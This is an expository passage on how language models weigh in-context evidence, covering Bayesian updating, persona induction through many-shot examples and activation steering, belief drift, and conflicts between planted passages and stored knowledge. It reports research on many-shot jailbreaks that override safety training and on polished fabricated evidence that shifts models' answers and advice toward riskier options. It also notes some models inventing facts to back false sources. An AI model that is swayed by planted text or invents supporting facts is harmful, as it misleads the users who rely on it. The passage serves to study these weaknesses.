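The log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. This is the same calculation as for the witnesses, except that taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

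In the quiz, suppose one list in a thousand is a wrong-answer list, in which 95% of the answers are wrong, compared with 5% in an ordinary list. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the list is a wrong-answer list by 19.

| Wrong answers so far | Probability of a wrong-answer list | Probability that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 7% |
| 2 | 27% | 29% |
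| 3 | 87% | 84% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% |

Someone who worked through this calculation would be right to predict a wrong answer, but would still be as sure as before that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because nothing in the calculation concerns Spain. In the same way, a model can update correctly on what kind of text it is reading and give false answers about the world as a result.

Whether it is a fault for a model to continue a series of wrong answers depends on what the user wanted. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next wrong answer when the earlier answers in a text are wrong. Developers want a chat assistant to answer truthfully in its own voice, but on this account that voice is one of many concepts the model can infer from a prompt. Fine-tuning gives it a high prior probability, but enough text that points to a different concept can outweigh that prior.

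### Teaching a model a persona

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested how well this account predicts what models do. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each set built around a different persona. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asked the model whether a certain statement is something it would say. The persona would answer yes to half the questions and no to the other half, so a model couldn't imitate it just by agreeing with everything.

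Bigelow and colleagues put up to 128 of these questions in the context, each with the persona's answer, as if they were earlier turns in the conversation. Then they asked a new question and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". They averaged the results over 100 random selections of examples. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

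They also altered the model's activations directly, a technique called activation steering. It starts from the difference between the average activations for answers that fit the persona and for answers that don't. The experimenter adds some multiple *m* of this difference to the model's activations while it processes the prompt. Since the push is the same whatever the prompt contains, Bigelow and colleagues treated it as a change in the prior odds. With *N* examples, their full model is

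$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the log prior odds of the persona, *a* measures how strongly steering works, and *γ* and *α* describe how evidence builds up. Earlier work found that examples have diminishing returns, which follow a power law. If the *n*th example adds evidence proportional to 1/*n*^*α*, the total grows roughly as *N*^(1−*α*). It would be proportional to *N* if every example counted equally.

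The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−log odds)), converts log odds into a probability and is S-shaped. The formula therefore predicts that the probability will follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and that steering will move the curve sideways without changing its shape. The model's behaviour matched both predictions. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to data from most of the steering strengths and used them to predict behaviour at the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. They also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's answers would become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, gave much the same overall results.

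That is a remarkably good fit for four numbers, but the test was easier than it may sound because the held-out data came from the same personas. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's response to a new persona can be predicted without first measuring it. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits single prompts, and it holds only for moderate steering. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50/50, even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini.

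The formula carried over to some quite different cases. With Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times as large, the correlation was again 0.98, but a handful of examples was enough to bring out the persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models readily claim anyway, such as an interest in science.

### Why the change is sudden

A numerical case shows how steady evidence can produce an abrupt change. If a persona has *b* = −6, the model gives the persona's answer about one time in 400. With *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of the number of examples.

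| Examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 25 | 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 7 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

The first 16 examples supply as much evidence as the next 48, but they raise the probability by only 12 percentage points, compared with 76 for the next 48. Most of the early evidence goes toward overcoming the prior, so it hardly affects the answers. Someone who tested this model with four examples and then with eight would probably conclude that examples don't matter much.

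The same holds for steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8% with no examples, and from 27% to 73% with 25 examples. It also lowers the crossover point from 36 examples to 16. Two influences that each look harmless when tested separately can therefore switch the model's behaviour when they occur together.

### Reversed labels

Personas are common in training text, so it isn't surprising that a model can pick one up. Giving familiar words new meanings is a harder test. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" consistently shuffled. The model learned the new scheme, and their formula predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas, as one would expect if very few texts use "positive" to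 mean "negative", because the prior odds would then be very low.

Researchers reported in 2023 that large models could learn reversed labels from examples and small ones couldn't. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) agrees, arguing that the ordinary meanings of the labels act as anchors in small models. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) could learn reversed labels on some tasks, such as classifying text as hateful or not hateful. So there is no fixed size below which models can't learn reversed labels.

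*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures separately how strongly the examples and the meanings of the words influence the answer. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the two influences were almost equal, so they nearly cancelled out when they conflicted. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the influence of the meanings was only 73% as strong as that of the examples, and the examples outweighed the meanings by 1.05 in log odds, or nearly 3 to 1. This margin grew with each increase in model size across the four sizes tested.

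A model that labels a gloomy sentence "positive" after 100 such examples has learned a convention rather than misjudged the sentence. The same ability lets examples teach a model a convention of answering falsely, and the answer alone doesn't show which kind of convention the model is following.

### Many-shot prompts after 2024

Many-shot prompts contain dozens to hundreds of worked examples. They became well known in 2024, when Anil and colleagues reported that enough examples of an assistant behaving badly could override models' safety training. The effect grew in a regular way with the number of examples, and the formula used for personas is partly an attempt to explain this pattern.

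Newer models resist the effect better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were much more resistant than the small open models in the same test, but the effect still grew with the number of examples in both models. Neither is among the strongest models now in use, so these results don't establish how the strongest ones behave.

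The formula suggests that the problem might persist if training only lowers *b*, by making a persona less likely at the outset. In the numerical case, lowering *b* from −6 to −10 would delay the crossover from 36 examples to 100 but wouldn't prevent it. A more lasting solution would have to reduce *γ*, the weight the examples carry as evidence of how the assistant will behave. A model could have good reason to give them little weight, since whoever wrote the prompt may have invented every earlier turn.

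### How closely models follow Bayes' theorem

Many processes other than Bayesian updating would produce S-shaped curves, so a good fit to average behaviour doesn't establish that models weigh evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by comparing probabilities from the same model.

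In one of their cases, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, and the candidates include William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. The speaker may also mention a preference for social observers. Imran and colleagues measured three things in separate runs: how probable each author was without the remark, how probable each was after it, and how probable the remark was from a speaker who had already named each author. For two candidates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and a piece of evidence *x*, Bayes' theorem requires these two quantities to be equal:

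$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and expected changes, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and preceding conversation. It would be 1 if the observed changes were always in proportion to the expected ones. The slope of the line through the data shows whether the observed changes were also large enough, and would also be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

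| Model family | Parameters, smaller and larger model (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Larger models almost always did better, and the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.906. But every model changed its probabilities too little. With a slope of 0.5, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 3. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this, though it seems related to how improbable their evidence sentences were as text.

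The trend may not continue. These models had only been pre-trained, and none had more than 15 billion parameters. An earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which measured the size of errors instead of a correlation, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency. The coefficient also uses the model's own likelihoods without testing whether they are accurate. A model that wrongly associated social observation with Shakespeare could get a perfect score by becoming more confident of Shakespeare whenever someone mentioned social observation.

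For the same reason, better updating doesn't necessarily protect a model against false text. A model that draws the right conclusion from subtle clues will learn more from honest examples, but it will also need fewer dishonest ones to be misled, as Llama-3.1-70B needed fewer with the personas. It would help if the model gave reasonable weight to the possibility that someone arranged the examples to produce this effect. Even a perfect Bayesian would be easy to fool if it considered that possibility negligible.

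### Changes of mind that one could have predicted

Bayes' theorem has another consequence that researchers can test without knowing the right answer to anything. Someone who is 60% confident of rain tomorrow can't reasonably expect to be 80% confident by this evening. Whatever makes them expect that should already have raised their confidence. New evidence may move them either way, but the average of their possible future beliefs, weighted by probability, has to equal their present one:

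$$E[\,b_{\text{later}} \mid b_{\text{now}}\,] = b_{\text{now}}$$

This is the martingale property, and the witnesses in the odds example satisfy it. One report would raise the probability of *A* from 1% to 2.9%, and the absence of a report would lower it to 0.5%. The chance of a report is 20.4%, so the weighted average of the two outcomes is exactly 1%.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a company testing a headache drug on 100 patients. After testing 50, the company asks a model to simulate the rest, to help it decide whether to stop the trial early. The simulated patients contain no new information about the drug, so they should not change the model's predictions on average over many simulations. If the predictions do shift on average, the model is treating its own simulated data as evidence.

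To look for such shifts, Falck and colleagues had models continue sequences generated by simple random processes. One process produced zeros and ones with a fixed probability. After seeing 50 values, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian for the next 25, but they strayed much more often when they continued for 100. GPT-4, the most capable model tested, sometimes strayed even within the first 25. The models, which also included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old, and few people use language models to continue random sequences.

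Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. But on a test of everyday reasoning, the answer it came to favour was correct 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once normally. Putting five answers from normal runs at the start of the sequence brought accuracy back to 78%. So the instruction to keep answering probably threw the model off at first, and it then settled near its early mistakes.

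Models that reason at length before answering also produce text that becomes part of their context. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, examined whether the opinion with which a model begins predicts the direction in which its reasoning will move it. They had another model rate the confidence that the text expressed at successive points, from 0 to 1, and fitted the line

$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{now}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{now}} + \text{error}$$

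The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be zero. If *M* is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 will rise by 0.04 more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.5.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Random errors in rating the initial confidence would make *M* too low, so they can't explain the positive scores.

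A likely explanation is that the opening lines of a chain of reasoning work like examples in a prompt. They establish a concept, in this case a text that argues for a certain view, and the model continues that text. Asking a model to think longer may then mostly add arguments for whatever view it wrote first.

### Evidence over many rounds

In a long interaction, evidence arrives gradually, and some of it conflicts. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied this with games in which a model must infer something hidden about its opponents. In the simplest game, the opponent follows one of two known strategies, and each move is evidence of which one. Because the strategies are known, the correct size of each update is also known. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient for the models' stated beliefs and for "internal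 beliefs" read from the activations with probes.

In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much better than stated ones, and in Llama-3.1-70B the updates were about the right size. But the coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10. It fell that far by the third turn in a version of poker and in a word game where one player has a hidden identity. The updates also became too small. Some of this decline may come from the method, because when a probe's output is close to 0 or 1, slight errors in it become large errors in log odds.

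These results are consistent with the smooth curves for personas, where every example pointed the same way and the totals could keep rising even as each new example counted for less. When the evidence is mixed, giving later examples less weight makes a model slow to revise an early impression. Sobotka and colleagues found that the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from the activations, and the middle moves the hardest. They point out that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at first, defecting in the middle and behaving well again at the end.

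The models also didn't make good use of what they had worked out. In about 95% of the simple games, a model would have earned more by choosing the best reply to the belief in its own activations. The same gap between a model's ratings and its actions appeared with the false payment notices.

### Training models to update better

Rewarding correct answers may not be the best way to train models to handle evidence better, though it is the obvious one. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer from the user's choices how much they care about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

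Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2 9B on the flights that users actually preferred and another on the recommendations, including the wrong ones, of a program that applies Bayes' theorem exactly. On new cases, the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on users' preferred flights. A model that agrees with the program can still recommend the wrong flight, because the evidence so far often isn't enough to determine what the user wants. But the program's recommendations follow from that evidence, while the user's choice in an early round depends partly on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, which makes it a noisier training signal.

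Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to recover the program's beliefs about the user from each copy's activations. The probes were more accurate on the copy that had learned from the program. They also replaced part of each copy's activations with a pattern that stood for a different belief about the user, and checked whether the recommendation changed only when it should. The copy trained on the program's answers got this right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other copy, which is close to chance. So the training seems to have changed what the model represents and how it uses those representations, not just its style of answering.

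When Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded beliefs into the exact program, it reached 86% agreement, only slightly better than the first copy's own result. For the copy trained on true answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that copy had represented useful information without using it. However, the task is narrow and has a known best solution. For most questions people ask, no program can supply the ideal belief to learn from.

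Without such a program, Kim and colleagues trained a model so that its first predictions matched the ones it would settle on after several answers. This greatly reduced the drift and kept accuracy about the same as with normal questioning. With five earlier answers in the context, it also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on all three of their tests. With only one earlier answer, calibration got worse on two of them. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

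### Consistency and accuracy

There is a mathematical reason to expect probabilistic coherence to improve accuracy. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities they gave and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't will have squared errors that add up to 0.45 if it rains and 0.65 if it doesn't. Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% lowers these totals to 0.405 and 0.605, so the score improves whether or not it rains. Bruno de Finetti proved that incoherent forecasts can always be improved in this way.

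But the guaranteed improvement can be small, and coherent forecasts can still be very inaccurate. The coherent believer who is 99% confident that Biden picked Castro has a total squared error of 1.96 out of a possible 2.

Models with more consistent beliefs tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found a strong correlation between the consistency of forecasting systems and their Brier scores. He et al. also found that forecasts were worse where the Martingale Score was further from zero, though they could not show this for decisions about academic papers. In Imran et al.'s data, models with higher coherence coefficients did significantly better on four of six standard tests of ability. But more capable models would probably be both more consistent and more accurate even if consistency contributed nothing to accuracy.

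To separate the two, researchers have to change a system's consistency and measure the effect on its accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using GPT-5.1, which could search the news before each forecast. When asked separately about related events, such a system may give a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%, which is impossible. For each question, Yuan and colleagues generated other questions that were logically related to it in known ways, then compared methods for making the forecasts consistent.

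| Method | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reconciles the forecasts, without special training | 4.0% worse | All |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | 2.8% better | All |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | 6.6% better | About half |
| A trained model reconciles the forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | 9.3% better | 82 to 90% |

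Both methods that achieved perfect consistency were less accurate than averaging ten forecasts, which does nothing to enforce consistency. Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If a system gives 40% for a win by at least 1% and 50% for a win by at least 5%, at least one number is wrong, but logic alone doesn't determine which to change. Raising the first to 50% or lowering the second to 40% would make them equally consistent.

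The best method used a model trained on the outcomes of past events. Its input included the numbers and the reasoning behind each forecast, including what the system had found in its searches. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the smallest adjustment had achieved without training.

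## One coherent passage against stored knowledge

A document can assert a wrong answer directly, unlike the examples in a many-shot prompt, which can lead a model to a wrong answer without mentioning the question. When a document contradicts something the model learned in training, as the Castro passage did, researchers call this a context-memory conflict. These conflicts are common in ordinary use because chatbots search the web, where pages contain mistakes, lies, and news from after the model's training.

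### Building and measuring a conflict

In 2023, Xie and colleagues used each model's own answers to build conflicts between a passage and the model's stored knowledge. They first asked a question with no document, such as who produced the film *The Cardinal*, and had the model write a short passage supporting its answer, Martin Ransohoff. They then chose a different answer of the same type, Otto Preminger, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own passage and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, since the first answer evidently didn't reflect firm stored knowledge. ChatGPT changed its answer 4.7% of the time, and Vicuna-33B, a weaker open model, did so 16.6% of the time.

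In the main experiments, the model sees one or more passages and chooses between its original answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". If *f*ₘ is how often it picks the original answer and *f*_c how often it picks the rival, the memorization ratio is

$$M = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

*M* measures how often a model keeps its original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Preminger did produce *The Cardinal*, so a model that kept its original answer would be wrong but still raise *M*. This matters because ChatGPT initially answered only 45% of the questions correctly on PopQA, a large set of questions about people, places and creative works, and Xie and colleagues kept its wrong answers in the experiment.

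*M* also leaves out every other kind of reply. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models that answered after reading a misleading passage repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time and gave the correct one from memory 4.3% of the time. That makes *M* 4.3/(4.3 + 59.6), or 6.7%. The other 36.2% of their answers, which don't affect *M*, were wrong in some different way.

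A low *M* can even mean that there was no conflict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that the older Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even with no false statement in the prompt, so they had no stored answer for the prompt to override.

### Swapped names and fresh passages

Earlier researchers often made false passages by replacing the answer wherever it appeared in a true one. Models tended to ignore these passages. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a swap turns a statement about Washington, D.C. into the claim that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT was told to use the passage but still answered "Washington D.C."

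The swap changes one name but leaves the details associated with the original name unchanged. Here the monument and the country still point to Washington, so a model can recover the original answer from the passage. In BonJour's terms, the passage contains an unexplained anomaly. The larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models kept their original answers more than the smaller ones, possibly because they were better at detecting such inconsistencies.

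A passage written from scratch has no details left over from an earlier text. ChatGPT wrote one saying that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the royal palace is there, and that the French government's website lists it as the capital. Anyone who knows about France will find this absurd, but the sentences all support each other. When Xie and colleagues showed models only two such passages, both for an answer that conflicted with the model's own, ChatGPT kept its original answer in 3.7% of cases on PopQA and GPT-4 in 8.9%. Of the 50 such cases they read, most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the original answer.

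It is less clear how much of this effect comes from the sentences supporting one another and how much from the absence of contradiction. A single false sentence with no support can already change most answers from some recent models. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that support adds to the effect. They tested 31 open models with bare statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, and the proportion of false answers rose by a median of 0.19.

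The coherent passage was also longer than the bare statement, so the researchers tested the effect of length by putting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the bare statement and the question. In one Pythia model, this raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, which suggests that coherence had little to do with the passage's effect in that model. In newer model families, the irrelevant paragraph had inconsistent effects, lowering the rate by as much as 28 percentage points in a Qwen3 model and 39 in a Ministral model, so length alone doesn't explain why the coherent passage worked in those families.

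### When both answers have support

Xie and colleagues also got a seemingly opposite result. When they showed models passages supporting their original answer alongside passages supporting a rival answer, the models became much more likely to keep the original.

| Passages for the original answer | Passages for the rival | *M*, ChatGPT | *M*, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
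| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

They called this a strong confirmation bias, meaning a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That label seems too strong when there is one passage on each side. If two passages are equally good evidence for opposite answers, they cancel out, and a reader who was 80% confident beforehand should still be 80% confident. Favouring the original answer is then reasonable, but ChatGPT didn't favour it.

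Doubling the evidence on both sides raised *M*, which is a better sign of bias because two passages against two should also cancel out. But some of the added passages came from Wikipedia and others from a model, so the two sides may not have been equally convincing.

Much of the jump from the first row of the table may come from the model seeing two answers instead of one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, studied a similar case with invented facts, which a model can't already know. Models including Claude Opus 5 answered questions from a shared store of notes. They repeated a false note 97 to 99% of the time when no other note contradicted it. With no filter on what went into the store, it held a false note in 62% of scenarios, but Gemma-3-12B gave the false answer in only 32% of scenarios. Competing true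 notes probably account for most of the difference.

True text can also outweigh false text within a single context. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o science questions with a true supporting text, then added sentences contradicting half of those in the text. GPT-4o answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.5% when given only the true text and 73% when given no text.

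Some models were very sensitive to the order of the passages, which shouldn't matter when weighing evidence. For Llama2-7B, with one passage on each side, *M* was 33% when the passage for its original answer came first and 83% when it came last. Google's PaLM 2 also favoured the last passage, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the first, and order had almost no effect on GPT-4. An experiment that always put the false passage last would therefore have made Llama2-7B look much easier to persuade than one that always put it first.

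Models also tend to stick to their stored knowledge more when the subject is well known. GPT-4's *M* reached about 80% for the PopQA subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. This is sensible, since a model is more likely to be right about a subject that came up often in training. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 of their 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest, perhaps because a model trained on enough text learns even obscure facts firmly.

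### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models store many more facts, but a single false sentence still changes their answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rates were nearly as high for questions about the best-known third of the subjects.

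Knowing the right answer made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. In a version of the test that reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence in 98.2% of cases where that answer had been right and 98.3% where it had been wrong.

Models resisted more when the conversation included their own earlier answer and the user then said that a new source disagreed. Claude followed the source 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%, and both rates fell to just over 70% for the best-known subjects. Gemini barely changed. The lower rates for the best-known subjects suggest that stored knowledge contributed to the resistance. But the earlier answer was also part of the context, so some of the resistance may have been a preference for agreeing with text already there.

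These experiments score a reply by which answer it contains, so they can miss a more useful response. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes replies in which models reported the passage's claim, gave the answer they remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. The original scoring had discarded these replies as undecided. They made up about a quarter of the cases for Qwen2.5-14B, but only one came from a model with 7 billion parameters and none came from smaller models. If the trend continues in larger models, experiments that allow only two outcomes will increasingly understate how often models notice a conflict.

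Ratings of false claims show the same contrast as the one between word swaps and fresh passages. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate subtle distortions of real news, and with no evidence its average rating was 1.94 out of 5. Crude fabricated evidence lowered the rating slightly, to 1.72, while polished evidence raised it to 3.91. For blatant falsehoods, which GPT-5 could more easily check against what it knew, polished evidence raised the rating from 1.19 to 2.86, so the model remained doubtful.

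Reasoning before answering didn't protect against polished evidence in this experiment. Qwen-turbo rated the subtle distortions about 2 out of 5 without evidence, whether or not it reasoned first. With polished evidence, its rating rose to 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and favor coherent arguments.

*IRB* (2026), by contrast, found that reasoning models were more reliable than others when they knew the answer but a search had returned the wrong material. The results probably differ because failed searches return text that is merely unhelpful, while Wan and colleagues' evidence had been revised several times to remove anything a model might object to. Reasoning may help a model discard unhelpful text but also give it more ways to be persuaded by the revised evidence. *IRB* also found that all the models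 reasoned less when they had documents to rely on.

Results like these depend heavily on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question could change how often a model used its stored answer by 80 percentage points or more. Fine-tuning made Qwen3 models more likely to follow the context, and the standard chat versions of Ministral less likely. A single number for how easily a model accepts false text therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

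### When following the passage is right

A model that always trusted its stored knowledge over documents would be useless for anything that had changed since its training. Argentina held the men's football World Cup title until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before then should accept a sentence reporting Spain's victory, even though a false report of a new champion would look the same.

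Whether a model should accept such a sentence depends partly on the kind of fact it concerns. Biden's choice of health secretary in 2020 can't go out of date, so there is no reason to expect a correction if the model learned it correctly. If the model is 99% confident in Becerra, the Castro passage would have to be 99 times as likely to appear if Castro were the right answer as if Becerra were, just to make the two equally probable. The model should have been less confident about the football champions before reading the passage, because the title changes hands.

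Models don't seem to make this distinction well. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were harder to persuade about facts that tend to change or attract dispute, when they should have been easier to persuade. This tendency predicted how a model responded to contrary text better than a fact's popularity did. One explanation is that the training data contained several versions of changeable facts, so a new version has to compete with more alternatives.

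Sometimes a user wants the model to report what a text says without judging it, as when asking for a summary of a conspiracy theorist's essay. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple task of this kind, in which nine open models had to turn sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Each set had an original version, a counterfactual version with other real names, places and dates swapped in, and a fictional version with invented ones.

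The models wrote up false data almost as faithfully as true data. On a scale from 1 to 5, their faithfulness was 0.049 lower for counterfactual data and 0.030 lower for fictional data than for factual data. The large models were also about equally faithful to data they had classified as counterfactual (4.92) and data they had classified as factual (4.94). There were exceptions, such as when the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620.

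Even the small average penalty may come partly from the model that graded the sentences. Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3 as the grader because its grades agreed fairly well with human grades. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose grades agreed less well, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177, more than three times as high. A researcher who chose a poor grader could therefore have reported a substantial conflict with stored knowledge.

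*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example of a grading error. A passage recommended treating a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and a model correctly reported the passage's answer to the question, that one can treat a toothache at home. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked this wrong because the advice was dangerous. It relied on its own knowledge instead of the text, when its job was only to compare the model's answer with the passage's.

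### Obeying a passage and believing it

In Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, models could call data false and then write it up faithfully, so a model repeating a claim is poor evidence that it believes the claim. Most question-answering experiments are more ambiguous, because a user who puts a sentence before a question may want an answer based on that sentence.

Jeripity Venkata separated the two by changing only the instructions. Each of 100 questions appeared in two versions with the same false sentence. In one version the model had to use only the document, and in the other it had to use its own knowledge and was told that the document might contain errors.

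| Model | Followed the false sentence when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

The first three models mostly gave the false answer because they treated the question as being about the document. They rarely gave it otherwise, which falls well short of believing it across situations. Llama's and DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret, because the sentence may have changed what they believed, or they may just be worse at following an instruction to ignore it.

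The instruction works less well against a fuller passage. Sun and colleagues used questions with more than one defensible answer and told models to answer only from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with it, but only 33.7% of the time when a realistic passage supported a different answer. When they rewrote the passage to be implausible, the figure rose to 71.8%. The realistic passages weren't false, so GPT-5.2 may have had good reason to change its answer on some questions. Still, it was supposed to disregard them, and it disregarded the implausible ones much more often.

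A model's explanation often doesn't show whether it was persuaded. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata had models reason step by step about the same questions under different instructions. One source falsely described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude twice recalled that Seki was an amateur astronomer who had discovered a famous comet and taught guitar. It concluded once that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and once that the source was wrong. In 71 pairs of responses with opposite answers, the reasoning in the two responses was nearly as similar as in pairs with the same answer.

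Some replies go further than following the source requires. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes claimed to know independently that a false statement was true, and invented facts to support it, such as a village called The Hague in Nebraska. An automatic search flagged this in 15% of the cases where the model followed the false source, though the true figure is probably nearer 9%. There are also signs that false claims in a prompt change models internally. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a probe rated false claims as more like known truths when the prompt supplied them.

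Asking a model for advice tests its beliefs better than asking it to repeat a claim, because the model has to use the claim. Wan and colleagues compared GPT-5's answers to 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without fabricated evidence in the context. The evidence changed 29% of its recommendations, often from cautious to riskier ones.

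## Copies counted as independent confirmation

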